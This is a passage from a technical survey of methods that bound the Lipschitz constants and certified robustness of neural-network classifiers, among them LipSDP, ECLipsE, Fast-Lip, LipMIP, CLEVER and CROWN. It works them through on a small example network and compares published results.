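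ReLUs between the layers can improve the alignment only a little, because each one either passes a coordinate on or sets it to zero. Scaman and Virmaux calculate that, for two random directions in a wide layer, the best choice of active units raises the alignment to 1/π, about 0.32, where 1 would be perfect. If each layer stretches one direction far more than all others, the product of the layers' norms is then too large by a factor of π for every activation layer. A network with five weight matrices has four activation layers, so the factor is π⁴, or about 97. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so this is a best case for what a better method could gain.

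The product also doesn't use the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. It holds for every activation function with Lipschitz constant 1, including ones that slope downwards, as Syed and Hu (2025) point out in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. If the first ReLU in the small network is replaced by the function t and the second by −t, both of which have constant 1, the logit of A becomes 2w·x, which does have constant 2. With ReLUs, only one hidden unit is active at a time, so the logit never changes at more than half that rate.

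To measure the total error, Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on points in the plane, where a grid search comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. With four layers, the search found 6.56 and the product was 33. With ten layers, the search found 17.1 and the product was 19,248. The true constant had less than tripled, while the product had grown almost 600-fold. For AlexNet the product was 36 million, which would guarantee that a class with probability 0.99 stays above 0.5 only within a distance of about 0.00000009.

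### Using the difference between two classes

The pairwise margin constant of Tsuzuku and colleagues, ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ L_prev, improves on the product with little extra computation. Here w_y and w_j are rows of the last weight matrix, W_K, and L_prev is the Lipschitz constant of all the layers before it. The pairwise constant is never larger than √2 ‖W_K‖₂ L_prev, and it can be much smaller. Adding the same vector to every row of W_K adds the same amount to every logit, so no probability changes. This can make the spectral norm of W_K arbitrarily large, but it doesn't change the differences between rows, so the pairwise constant stays the same. Pairs of classes with similar rows, such as two breeds of dog, also get small constants. A network with 1,000 classes has 499,500 pairs, but each pair requires computing the length of only one vector.

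In the small network, w_A − w_B is (1, 1), which has length √2, and L_prev is also √2. The margin's Lipschitz constant is therefore √2 · √2 = 2, down from 2.83. This raises the lower bound on the probability of A to sigmoid(0) = 0.5 at radius 1, but the bound is still only 0.018 at radius 3.

### SeqLip

Where a ReLU network is differentiable, its gradient is the product of its weight matrices with a diagonal matrix between each consecutive pair. Each diagonal entry is 1 if the corresponding unit is active and 0 if it is inactive. The largest norm of this product over all possible diagonal matrices is an upper bound on L, but there are far too many combinations to try. Scaman and Virmaux's second method, SeqLip, splits this search into one smaller search per hidden layer.

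Each weight matrix has a singular value decomposition W_i = U_i Σ_i V_iᵀ, where U_i and V_i only rotate or reflect, and Σ_i does the stretching. SeqLip computes

L ≤ Π_i max over D_i of ‖S_{i+1} V_{i+1}ᵀ D_i U_i S_i‖₂

Here D_i is the diagonal matrix for hidden layer i, with entries between 0 and 1. For the first and last weight matrices, S_i is Σ_i. Every other matrix appears in two factors, so S_i is the square root of Σ_i in each. The maximum always occurs with every entry of D_i at 0 or 1, so for a layer of 20 ReLUs a program can try all of the settings, of which there are roughly one million.

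The small network has one hidden layer, so it has one factor. With D = diag(d₁, d₂), the gradient of the margin is (d₁ − d₂)w, whose length is at most 1. SeqLip therefore finds the exact constant.

For the ten-layer networks with two-dimensional inputs, SeqLip reduced the product from 19,248 to 2,463, which is still 144 times the steepness the grid search found. Splitting the search loses information because the setting that is worst for one factor may not be worst for the next.

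Wider layers have too many settings to try, so Scaman and Virmaux search for the maximum by gradient ascent. On small networks this came within 0.01% of the full search. But if the ascent stops short of the maximum, the result is too small, and there is no way to tell from the output. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) leaves SeqLip out of its comparisons because it is not a true upper bound. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux also kept only the 200 largest singular values of each layer. Their figure of 5.45 million, a sixth of the product, is therefore an estimate and cannot support a sound lower bound on a probability.

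### LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the search over settings with a semidefinite programme, a kind of convex optimisation problem in which the unknowns form matrices. The method, LipSDP, compares two arbitrary inputs. Let Δv be the difference that they make to the input of one hidden unit, and Δu the difference in that unit's output. The ratio Δu/Δv for a ReLU is between 0 and 1, and so

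Δu (Δv − Δu) ≥ 0

For an activation function whose slope lies between α and β, the constraint is (Δu − αΔv)(βΔv − Δu) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each unit's constraint by a weight λ_i ≥ 0 and adds the results. It then looks for the smallest ρ for which the weighted sum implies ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², where Δx and Δf are the differences in the network's input and output. The Lipschitz constant is then at most √ρ.

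Every term is a square or a product of two differences, so the proof reduces to a condition on a matrix. With one hidden layer of ReLUs, and a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, the condition is

[ −ρI , W_1ᵀT ; T W_1 , W_2ᵀW_2 − 2T ] ≼ 0

T is the diagonal matrix of the weights λ_i, and ≼ 0 means that the matrix to its left has no positive eigenvalue. The condition is linear in ρ and T, so a solver can find the smallest ρ that satisfies it.

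The small network is simple enough to write out the proof that the solver would find. Let s be the change in w·x, and let a and b be the changes in the outputs of the two hidden units. The margin changes by a + b. With both weights equal to 1,

s² − (a + b)² = 2a(s − a) + 2b(−s − b) + (s − a + b)²

None of the three terms on the right can be negative, because the first two are the slope constraints of the two units and the third is a square. So |a + b| is at most |s|, and the margin's Lipschitz constant is 1.

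Syed and Hu show that one choice of weights gives the product of spectral norms, so the optimum of LipSDP is never worse than this product.

The version published in 2019 contains a mistake that matters to anyone using old code. Besides the constraint on each unit, it allowed constraints on pairs of units, which wrongly assume that Δu₁ − Δu₂ relates to Δv₁ − Δv₂ as a single unit's output relates to its input. If one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0, both inputs rise by 1 but only the first output changes, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ is 0 while Δu₁ − Δu₂ is 1. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) keeps T diagonal, which removes the pair constraints, and notes that this avoids the published counterexamples. Fazlyab and colleagues had reported that the version with all pairs almost matched a lower bound on the true constant,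 but because that version isn't sound, the result is little evidence of how tight the diagonal version is.

GELU's slope falls to about −0.13, so the constraint for slopes between 0 and 1 does not cover it. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) generalises the programme to allow different slope limits for each unit. Other activation functions act on several units together. MaxMin, for example, sorts units in pairs. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) derives constraints for three such functions that are common in networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

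### Solving one layer at a time

LipSDP's matrix has a row for every hidden unit in the network. For n hidden layers of m units each, Xu and Sivaranjani estimate that solving LipSDP takes time on the order of n⁴m⁴. But only neighbouring layers share non-zero blocks, so the condition on the whole matrix splits exactly into a sequence of smaller conditions, one per layer. Their method, ECLipsE, goes through the layers in order and solves a small semidefinite programme for each, taking the next layer's weights into account. This takes time on the order of nm⁴ in total, but choosing the programmes' variables one layer at a time may miss the best overall combination.

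A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no solver. In Syed and Hu's notation it starts from M_1 = I and computes for each hidden layer k

Λ_k = I / ‖W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ‖₂

M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_k W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ Λ_k

The final constant is √‖W_K M_K⁻¹ W_Kᵀ‖₂. When the input changes by a vector of length 1, the resulting change in the values entering layer k lies within an ellipsoid described by the matrix M_k. The product of norms in effect replaces this ellipsoid with a ball at every layer, which discards information about which directions earlier layers have stretched.

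Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on random networks, using a laptop and a limit of 15 minutes. For networks with 80 units per layer, the table gives each constant as a share of the product of norms, followed by the run time:

| Layers | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE | LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 (0.004 s) | 0.84 (1.4 s) | 0.84 (8.8 s) |
| 10 | 0.91 (0.02 s) | 0.83 (12 s) | 0.83 (44 s) |
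| 20 | 0.88 (0.05 s) | 0.77 (28 s) | 0.76 (303 s) |
| 50 | 0.82 (0.09 s) | 0.67 (82 s) | no result |
| 100 | 0.75 (0.14 s) | 0.56 (157 s) | no result |

ECLipsE's Lipschitz bounds are almost as tight as LipSDP's on networks where both finish. ECLipsE scales worse with width than with depth. It took more than half an hour on a network with 50 layers of 300 units, while ECLipsE-Fast took under 16 seconds on one with 50 layers of 1,000 units.

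A share of 0.56 extends the distance over which a class probability is guaranteed to stay above a chosen level by a factor of 1.8. This is useful, but small compared with the thousandfold error that Scaman and Virmaux measured for ten-layer networks. The two experiments used different networks, and Xu and Sivaranjani did not know the true Lipschitz constants of theirs, so we cannot tell from the table how loose the bounds still are.

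The constants they report for CPLip, an older method, seem to be missing a factor of 2. These constants are the tightest reported on small networks, but in all 18 cases where CPLip finished, its value is half that of a simplified LipSDP, to within rounding. They also tested LipDiff, which replaces the semidefinite solver with a method that runs on graphics processors. For networks with 80 units per layer, LipDiff returned constants between 1.7 and 156 times the plain product.

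Syed and Hu improved ECLipsE-Fast by changing how it chooses Λ_k. Their simplest variant multiplies Λ_k by a number between 0 and 2. Another replaces the spectral norm in Λ_k with sums along the matrix's rows, which are quicker to compute. All the variants are fast and give valid bounds, so Syed and Hu suggest running several and keeping the smallest constant. For four networks trained to recognise MNIST digits, the best variant lowered the constant by 3% to 8%, for example from 18.8 to 17.3. With a constant of 17.3, a digit that has probability 0.99 keeps a probability above 0.5 within a distance of 0.19 of the original input.

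For a random network with 100 layers of 100 units, ECLipsE-Fast gave a Lipschitz bound of 74.6 and the row-sum variant gave 67.6. Xu and Sivaranjani's slower ECLipsE had given 57.7 for the same network after about three minutes, so the new variant closed roughly two fifths of the gap with almost no extra computation. No variant was best on every network, and setting c to 1.3 gave smaller constants for the MNIST networks but larger ones for the deep random networks.

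In ECLipsE-Fast, M_K does not depend on the last layer's weights, so it can be computed once and reused for all the class differences described earlier. The margin constant for any pair of classes y and j is then √((w_y − w_j) M_K⁻¹ (w_y − w_j)ᵀ). *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for networks that control machines. Its stability conditions keep the last two layers in matrix form rather than reducing the whole network to a single number, as a simpler test would, so their size does not grow with depth.

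According to *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026), semidefinite programming remains a leading way to get Lipschitz constants efficiently, although exact algorithms exist for small networks.

On the small network, ECLipsE-Fast gives a margin constant of √2. Multiplying Λ_1 by c changes this to √(2/c), which is 1.24 for c = 1.3 and approaches 1 as c approaches 2. ECLipsE itself gives 1, since with a single hidden layer it solves the same problem as LipSDP. The table gives each method's constant for the margin and the resulting lower bounds on the probability of A:

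| Method | Margin constant | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms, with √2 | 2.83 | 0.304 | 0.002 |
| Product with class difference | 2 | 0.500 | 0.018 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.41 | 0.642 | 0.096 |
| SeqLip, ECLipsE, LipSDP | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| True minimum | | 0.731 | 0.500 |

The margin changes at rate 1 on both sides of the fold, so no smaller constant is possible here, and the gap at radius 3 remains.

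## Lipschitz constants that hold only near the input

A Lipschitz constant that has to hold only inside the ball can give a much better bound than a global one. Suppose a two-class network has a single input t, the given input is t = 0, and the margin is

m(t) = 3 + t − 10 ReLU(−2 − t)

The margin has slope 1 for t above −2 and slope 11 below that. In the ball of radius 1, the local constant is 1, so the probability is at least sigmoid(3 − 1) = 0.881. With the global constant of 11, the lower bound is sigmoid(3 − 11) = 0.0003.

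The slope at the centre of the ball is not a valid local constant. For a ball of radius 3, extrapolating from the slope at t = 0 gives a minimum margin of 0 and a minimum probability of 0.5, but at t = −3 the margin is −10 and the probability is 0.00005.

### Dividing the margin by the steepest gradient

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used local Lipschitz constants to derive a robustness guarantee for individual inputs. They expected local constants to give much better guarantees than global ones because an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over wide regions, with sharp transitions between classes. The transitions determine the global constant, but local constants are much smaller throughout most of these regions.

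Their proof follows the margin m_j = z_y − z_j along the straight path from x to another input x + δ in the ball of radius R. The margin at the end of the path is

m_j(x + δ) = m_j(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇m_j(x + tδ)·δ dt

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ∇m_j·δ is never below −‖∇m_j‖₂‖δ‖₂. The whole path lies in the ball, so the gradient's length along it is at most L_j(R), the greatest length that it reaches anywhere in the ball. Therefore

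m_j(x + δ) ≥ m_j(x) − L_j(R)‖δ‖₂

and the predicted class cannot change within a distance of

min( R, min over j of m_j(x)/L_j(R) )

The certified radius must be capped at R because L_j(R) is valid only inside the ball of radius R. A larger R raises the cap but may also raise L_j(R), so one chooses the R that gives the largest certified radius. To bound a probability at a given radius ε, one sets R = ε and puts the lower bounds m_j(x) − L_j(ε)ε into the softmax formula for separate margins.

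*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) tightens the inequality by replacing L_j(ε)ε with the integral of L_j(t) from 0 to ε. This is valid because a point at distance t from x lies in the ball of radius t, so L_j(t) bounds how fast the margin can change there. In the one-input example at radius 3, the single constant of 11 allows the margin to fall by 33, to −30. The integral is 2 × 1 + 1 × 11 = 13, which gives the true minimum of −10. In practice, a program divides the radius into steps and uses the constant for the outer edge of each step, which keeps the bound sound. *RecurJac* used 30 steps.

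Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires a continuously differentiable network, which rules out ReLUs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, extended it to ReLU networks using one-sided derivatives. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, proved a version for every Lipschitz continuous function. At a fold they use Clarke's generalised Jacobian, which contains the gradients of the adjoining flat pieces and all weighted averages of them. An average is never longer than the longest gradient in it, so the folds do not raise the constant. (The survey by Luo and colleagues states this result only for convex functions, which would exclude most networks.)

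Software can return a wrong gradient exactly on a fold. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2t − ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), which equals t everywhere. PyTorch sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so it computes a slope of 2 at t = 0 instead of 1. Jordan and Dimakis prove that such errors can occur only for exceptional choices of weights.

### Finding the units that cannot switch

The gradient of a margin in a ReLU network depends on the input only through which units are active. A bound on the gradient over the whole ball must cover every pattern of active units that might occur there, but a program can often rule out most patterns.

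Calculating a local Lipschitz constant starts with bounding the input to each ReLU over the ball. In the first hidden layer, a unit with weight vector u and constant b receives u·x + b, and over the ball this input ranges from exactly u·x + b − ε‖u‖₂ to u·x + b + ε‖u‖₂. The unit is on throughout the ball if the whole range is positive, off if it is all negative, and undecided otherwise. Deeper layers need interval arithmetic or the linear bounds of the next section, which usually give ranges wider than the true ones. A range that is too wide may leave a unit undecided when its state is fixed, which can loosen the final bound but keeps it valid.

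The simplest use of this information is to reduce the product of spectral norms. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) delete every unit that is off throughout the ball. Deleting a unit removes a row from the matrix before it and a column from the matrix after it. Removing rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the local product is never larger than the global one.

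If no unit is off throughout the ball, deletion doesn't improve the bound. Units that are on throughout the ball can't be deleted, because their outputs still vary with the input. Huang and colleagues therefore cap each ReLU at a threshold that the network learns in training. A unit whose input stays above its threshold has a constant output, so it can also be deleted. Training networks to have many constant units let them remove more than 45% of the rows and columns. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255, their certified robust accuracy was 54.3% with capped ReLUs and 60.7% with a capped version of MaxMin. Deletion alone would probably help ordinary networks less, because they aren't trained to have constant units.

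### Bounding the gradient entry by entry

Hein and Andriushchenko computed their constants for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of the ReLU. For these networks, the squared length of a margin's gradient is a sum over pairs of hidden units, where each term is a fixed coefficient times the slopes of the two units. They used the largest possible slopes where the coefficient is positive and the smallest where it is negative. The resulting local constants were up to 8 times smaller than those from global bounds on the separate logits. They noted that the calculation quickly becomes computationally demanding with more layers.

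Fast-Lip, a method that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, handles deeper networks by bounding each entry of the gradient separately. With one hidden layer, entry k of the gradient is

Σ_r v_r d_r W_rk

where v_r is the difference between the two classes' weights for hidden unit r, W_rk is the unit's weight for input k, and d_r is 1 if the unit is on. For the upper bound, Fast-Lip switches on the undecided units whose terms are positive and switches off the others. For the lower bound it does the reverse. With more layers, it carries the resulting intervals through one matrix at a time. It then takes the largest absolute value that each entry can have and computes the length of the vector of these values.

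That vector may be much longer than any real gradient, because each entry is computed from the pattern that makes that entry largest. If the gradient is (1, 0) in one part of the ball and (0, 1) in another, the entrywise maxima are (1, 1), with length √2. For n inputs, this step can overestimate the length by a factor of up to √n, or about 55 for a small colour picture.

Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lip with the product of norms on ordinary networks. The table gives the average certified L2 radius for 100 test images, each with a randomly chosen rival class, and the average distance at which an attack reached that class:

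| Network | Product of norms | Fast-Lip | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 0.402 | 0.590 | 1.88 |
| MNIST, 3 layers | 0.102 | 0.270 | 2.04 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 0.177 | 0.065 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR, 5 layers | 0.0033 | 0.0142 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR, 6 layers | 0.0108 | 0.0033 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR, 7 layers | 0.0003 | 0.0041 | 0.97 |

The local method gives a larger Lipschitz constant than the global product on two of the six networks. Both constants are valid, so one can compute both and keep the smaller. But for the deeper networks, even the larger of the two certified radii is a tiny fraction of the distance at which the attack succeeded. A companion method that relaxes the ReLUs linearly and bounds the margin directly certified larger radii on all six networks.

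RecurJac reduces the error that builds up between layers. Like Fast-Lip, it bounds the derivative of the margin with respect to each hidden unit. If a unit's derivative has the same sign throughout the ball, RecurJac can determine which slope of that unit's ReLU is worst for each gradient entry and fix the slope at that value. It then merges the weight matrices on either side, which leaves a network with one layer fewer, and repeats the procedure. It uses separate intervals only for units whose derivative may have either sign.

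Zhang and colleagues measured local constants over L∞ balls and found some up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. As the ball grows, the local constant levels off at a value that holds for all inputs, and even that value was orders of magnitude below the product of norms. Computing one constant for a ten-layer CIFAR network took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core. The certified radii improved less. For MNIST networks trained on attacked images, with the runner-up class as the rival, the L∞ radius rose from 0.096 to 0.116 for three layers and from 0.042 to 0.074 for four.

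Later work replaces the intervals with linear bounds. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) treats the backward calculation of the gradient as an extension of the network and propagates linear bounds through the extended network. Its method gave the tightest local L∞ constants of the relaxed methods compared and ran much faster than exact search.

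The semidefinite methods of the previous section can also be made local. ECLipsE-Gen-Local can set both slope limits to 1 for a unit that is on throughout the ball, and to 0 for a unit that is off throughout it.

### Exact local constants

Jordan and Dimakis's method, LipMIP, finds the exact local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network for L1 or L∞ distances. It solves a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Here, those variables indicate which ReLUs are on. Linear constraints allow only the on/off patterns that some input in the region produces. Further constraints encode the backward calculation of the gradient, and a solver maximises the gradient's norm. The search can take exponential time, but stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound on the constant.

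The table shows how far the constants from methods that need less computation exceeded the exact ones. The first network distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, and its constants hold over L∞ balls of radius 0.1. The second has ten inputs and uses synthetic data, and its constants hold over the whole unit cube.

| Method | Digits | Time | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 0% | 69 s | 0% |
| LipMIP with relaxed 0–1 variables | 39% | 0.23 s | 362% |
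| Fast-Lip | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% |
| LipSDP | 114% | 21 s | 39% |
| Product of norms | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% |

Fast-Lip gives tighter bounds than LipSDP on the small balls, where it can fix the states of many units, and much looser ones over the whole cube. The comparison puts the product of norms at a disadvantage, because it is an L2 constant that Jordan and Dimakis multiplied by √n to convert to L∞ distances. The networks were also tiny, with at most 30 units per hidden layer.

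LipMIP needs a region with flat sides, so an L2 ball has to be replaced by a box that encloses it. The constant also has to hold for L2 distances. An L∞ constant already does, because the L∞ distance between two points is never larger than the L2 distance, but an L1 constant must be multiplied by √n. LipMIP's constant is exact for its own norm but may be loose for an L2 ball. For the small example network at radius 1, the L∞ constant of the margin is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the L1 constant is 0.8, which converts to 1.13. These give lower bounds of 0.646 and 0.704 on the probability of A, compared with 0.731 from the true L2 constant.

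### Estimates from sampled gradients

None of the sound methods above gives useful bounds for large, ordinarily trained image classifiers. CLEVER runs on such classifiers, but it estimates the local Lipschitz constant instead of bounding it. Weng and colleagues introduced CLEVER in the paper that extended the guarantee to ReLU networks.

CLEVER draws random inputs from the ball and computes the length of the margin's gradient at each. The largest length in a sample is usually below the true constant and never above it. To estimate the constant, CLEVER divides the samples into batches, records the largest length in each, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. Extreme value theory allows only three families of limiting distributions for maxima, and only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. CLEVER uses the fitted upper end as its estimate of the local constant. The score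 is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at the ball's radius. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 inputs, or 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class.

CLEVER scores are much larger than certified radii. For the seven-layer CIFAR network above, the average score was 0.51, while Fast-Lip certified a radius of 0.004 and the attack needed a distance of 0.97. But an attack sometimes succeeds at a distance smaller than the score, which proves that the score is too high. With random rival classes and L2 distances, this happened for 23% of the images on Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, and for 2% on two others. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was fairly small in these cases.

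They also tested whether the maxima fit the reverse Weibull distribution and could almost never reject the fit. This supports the extrapolation if the samples are representative, but the test cannot detect a small steep region that no sample hits. On the digit networks for which Jordan and Dimakis knew the exact constant, CLEVER's estimate was on average 37% too low, hardly better than the largest gradient in a plain random sample, which was 42% too low. A constant that is 37% too low makes the distance about 1.6 times too large. On the synthetic data, CLEVER's estimate was 28% too high.

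Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a network to round each input value in steps of 1/255. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps. CLEVER's random samples almost surely miss the jumps, so it treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

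A staircase is not Lipschitz continuous, so Goodfellow also replaced the jumps with steep ramps. The function then meets CLEVER's conditions, and narrowing the ramps makes the chance of sampling one as small as desired. He added that rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can have a similar effect. For example, a sigmoid unit whose input is far from zero may have a computed gradient of exactly zero. A user cannot tell from CLEVER's output whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

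Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final softmax, and its many random samples are likely to reach beyond small regions where gradients are masked. For a staircase function, they compute the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet classifier with random rival classes. Rounding the colours to 3 bits lowered the average score from 0.356 to 0.262, and using JPEG compression instead lowered it to 0.278, so neither step produced a falsely high score.

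The reply addresses only masking that the user knows about, and Goodfellow had already acknowledged that such a user might get reasonable estimates by removing the staircase. The reply does not address unnoticed masking or make the estimate a sound bound, so a probability computed from a CLEVER constant is not a guarantee.

Weng and colleagues also proved a guarantee that does use the gradient at the centre, for networks with smooth activation functions. If b is the length of the margin's gradient at x, and a is the greatest spectral norm that its matrix of second derivatives reaches in the ball, then

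m_j(x′) ≥ m_j(x) − bε − aε²/2

The last term covers any increase in slope between the centre and the edge of the ball. The formula would give a sound bound if the value of a were proved, but a was also estimated by sampling. The formula does not apply to ReLU networks, because their second derivatives are zero away from the folds and do not exist on them.

### The small network at both radii

In the small example network at radius 1, w·x stays between 1 and 3 throughout the ball, the first hidden unit stays on, and the second stays off. The margin's gradient is therefore always w, the local constant is 1, and the lower bound on the probability of A is sigmoid(2 − 1) = 0.731. The network reaches this minimum at x − w. Deleting the second unit also makes the product of norms exact, whereas the global version with the class difference gave a bound of 0.5.

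At radius 3, w·x ranges from −1 to 5, so each unit can be on or off within the ball. The table compares the methods, using the class difference for the product and treating the ReLU as the limit of Hein and Andriushchenko's smooth function. The last column integrates the constants for smaller balls instead of using a single constant. The second unit is off in the balls with radius up to 2.

| Method | Bound at radius 1 | Constant at radius 3 | Bound at radius 3 | Bound with integral |
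|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product after deletion | 0.731 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Hein and Andriushchenko | 0.731 | 1.41 | 0.096 | 0.196 |
| Fast-Lip, RecurJac | 0.731 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| True minimum | 0.731 | | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The true local constant at radius 3 is still 1, because the gradient is w on one side of the fold and −w on the other, and both have length 1. The bound therefore stays at 0.269. The constant depends only on the gradient's length, so the bound doesn't account for the change of direction that makes the margin rise after the fold. The margin is the sum of two ReLU outputs, so it is never negative, but using that fact requires bounds on the units' outputs as well as on their slopes.

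## Propagating linear and semidefinite bounds through the layers

Bound propagation uses information about direction that a Lipschitz constant does not include. It bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines, then combines these bounds into one linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of this function over an L2 ball has a simple formula.

### From the margin back to the input

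The standard algorithm is CROWN, from *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018). Like the local Lipschitz methods, it needs a range from l to u for the input t of each ReLU over the ball. A unit that stays on outputs t and a unit that stays off outputs 0, so neither needs an approximation. For an undecided unit, where l < 0 < u, CROWN uses two lines:

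αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. By default, CROWN sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the area between the lines small.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. It replaces each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line. The result is a linear function of the inputs to that layer's ReLUs. These inputs are weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes the sums, collects the new weights, and repeats the step until it reaches the network's input:

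m(x′) ≥ a·x′ + c for every x′ in the ball

If a unit raises the margin by one route and lowers it by another, collecting the weights before choosing the lines lets the two effects partly cancel in the unit's new weight. Interval arithmetic would instead take the worst case of each effect separately.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving the input by at most ε lowers a·x′ by at most ε‖a‖₂, and a move straight against a achieves this. The minimum of a·x′ + c over the ball is therefore

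a·x + c − ε‖a‖₂

For an L∞ ball, the sum of the absolute values of a's entries replaces ‖a‖₂, because this last step uses the dual of the norm that defines the ball.

The same procedure computes the ranges, bounding each hidden unit in turn instead of the margin. The amount of computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers. In 2018, CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units. With ten classes, a program computes nine margin bounds and puts them into the softmax formula for separate margins.

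An earlier method, Fast-Lin, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN's free choice of slope raised certified radii by up to 26%. Equal slopes are still convenient because they let a layer's upper and lower bounds share one set of weights. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses them in a cryptographic version of bound propagation, where the owner of a network and the owner of an input compute the bound together without either seeing the other's data. The computation takes 0.1 to 200 seconds.

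### Choosing the slopes

In the small network at radius 1, no unit is undecided, so the last step gives 2 − ‖w‖₂ = 1. The resulting probability bound is 0.731, which is the true minimum. If the verifier accepts only boxes, the user has to enclose the ball in a box, which lowers the bound to 0.646, the same as with the L∞ Lipschitz constant.

At radius 3, both units are undecided. The first receives t = w·x, which lies between −1 and 5, and the second receives −t. With lower slopes α₁ and α₂,

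margin ≥ α₁t − α₂t = (α₁ − α₂)t

CROWN's default slopes are 1 and 0, which correspond to ReLU(t) ≥ t and ReLU(−t) ≥ 0. The lower bound on the margin is then t, whose minimum is −1, so the probability bound is 0.269. If the two slopes are equal, the terms in t cancel and the margin bound is 0, so the probability bound is 0.5, which is the true minimum.

| Method | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|
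| Box around the ball, default slopes | 0.646 | 0.100 |
| Ball, default slopes | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Ball, Fast-Lin's slopes (5/6 and 1/6 at radius 3) | 0.731 | 0.339 |
| Ball, best slopes | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| True minimum | 0.731 | 0.500 |

*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) searches for the best slopes by gradient ascent, a method now known as α-CROWN. Any slopes between 0 and 1 give a sound bound, so the search can stop at any time. One formula in the paper minimises over the slopes where it should maximise. In the small network, a gradient step from the default slopes lowers α₁ and raises α₂, which leads towards the exact answer.

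With the best slopes, the bound on the final margin equals that of a linear programme that uses the same ranges and constrains each undecided unit with the upper line and both lower lines, t and 0. α-CROWN runs much faster on graphics processors than a general linear programming solver. It can also optimise the slopes that determine the ranges, and so give a better bound than a linear programme that keeps the original ranges fixed.

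### The limit for relaxing one neuron at a time

The three lines of the linear programme form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over its range. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that CROWN, Fast-Lin and several methods with different derivations all solve this programme, exactly or approximately. None of them can give a better bound than the programme gives when it is also used to compute the tightest ranges it can. The same limit applies to α-CROWN. Salman and colleagues also proved that the Lagrangian dual of the original problem, with the ReLUs left unrelaxed, has the same optimum, so switching to the dual doesn't tighten the bound.

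To find out how much this limit matters, they solved a linear programme for every hidden unit as well as for the margins. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. They used L∞ balls and counted the test digits for which an input in the ball might receive the wrong label. For a network with two hidden layers, trained on attacked images, an attack succeeded on 15.9% of the digits at radius 0.1. A fast approximate method gave an upper bound of 71.3% on the share of digits that could be mislabelled. Solving every programme exactly lowered the bound to 61.6%, and an exact search with an hour per problem lowered it to 34.4%.

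The results were much closer for a network of the same design trained with the relaxation. The true share was 14.5%, the best single-neuron relaxation gave 17.2%, and the fast method gave 18.3%. Better solvers therefore helped little on either network, whereas the training method made a large difference.

Later methods get past the limit by adding constraints that link several neurons, or by splitting undecided units into cases, as branch and bound does. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead narrows the ranges by sampling. Its bounds are tighter but hold only with a stated probability, so they are not sound lower bounds in the sense used here.

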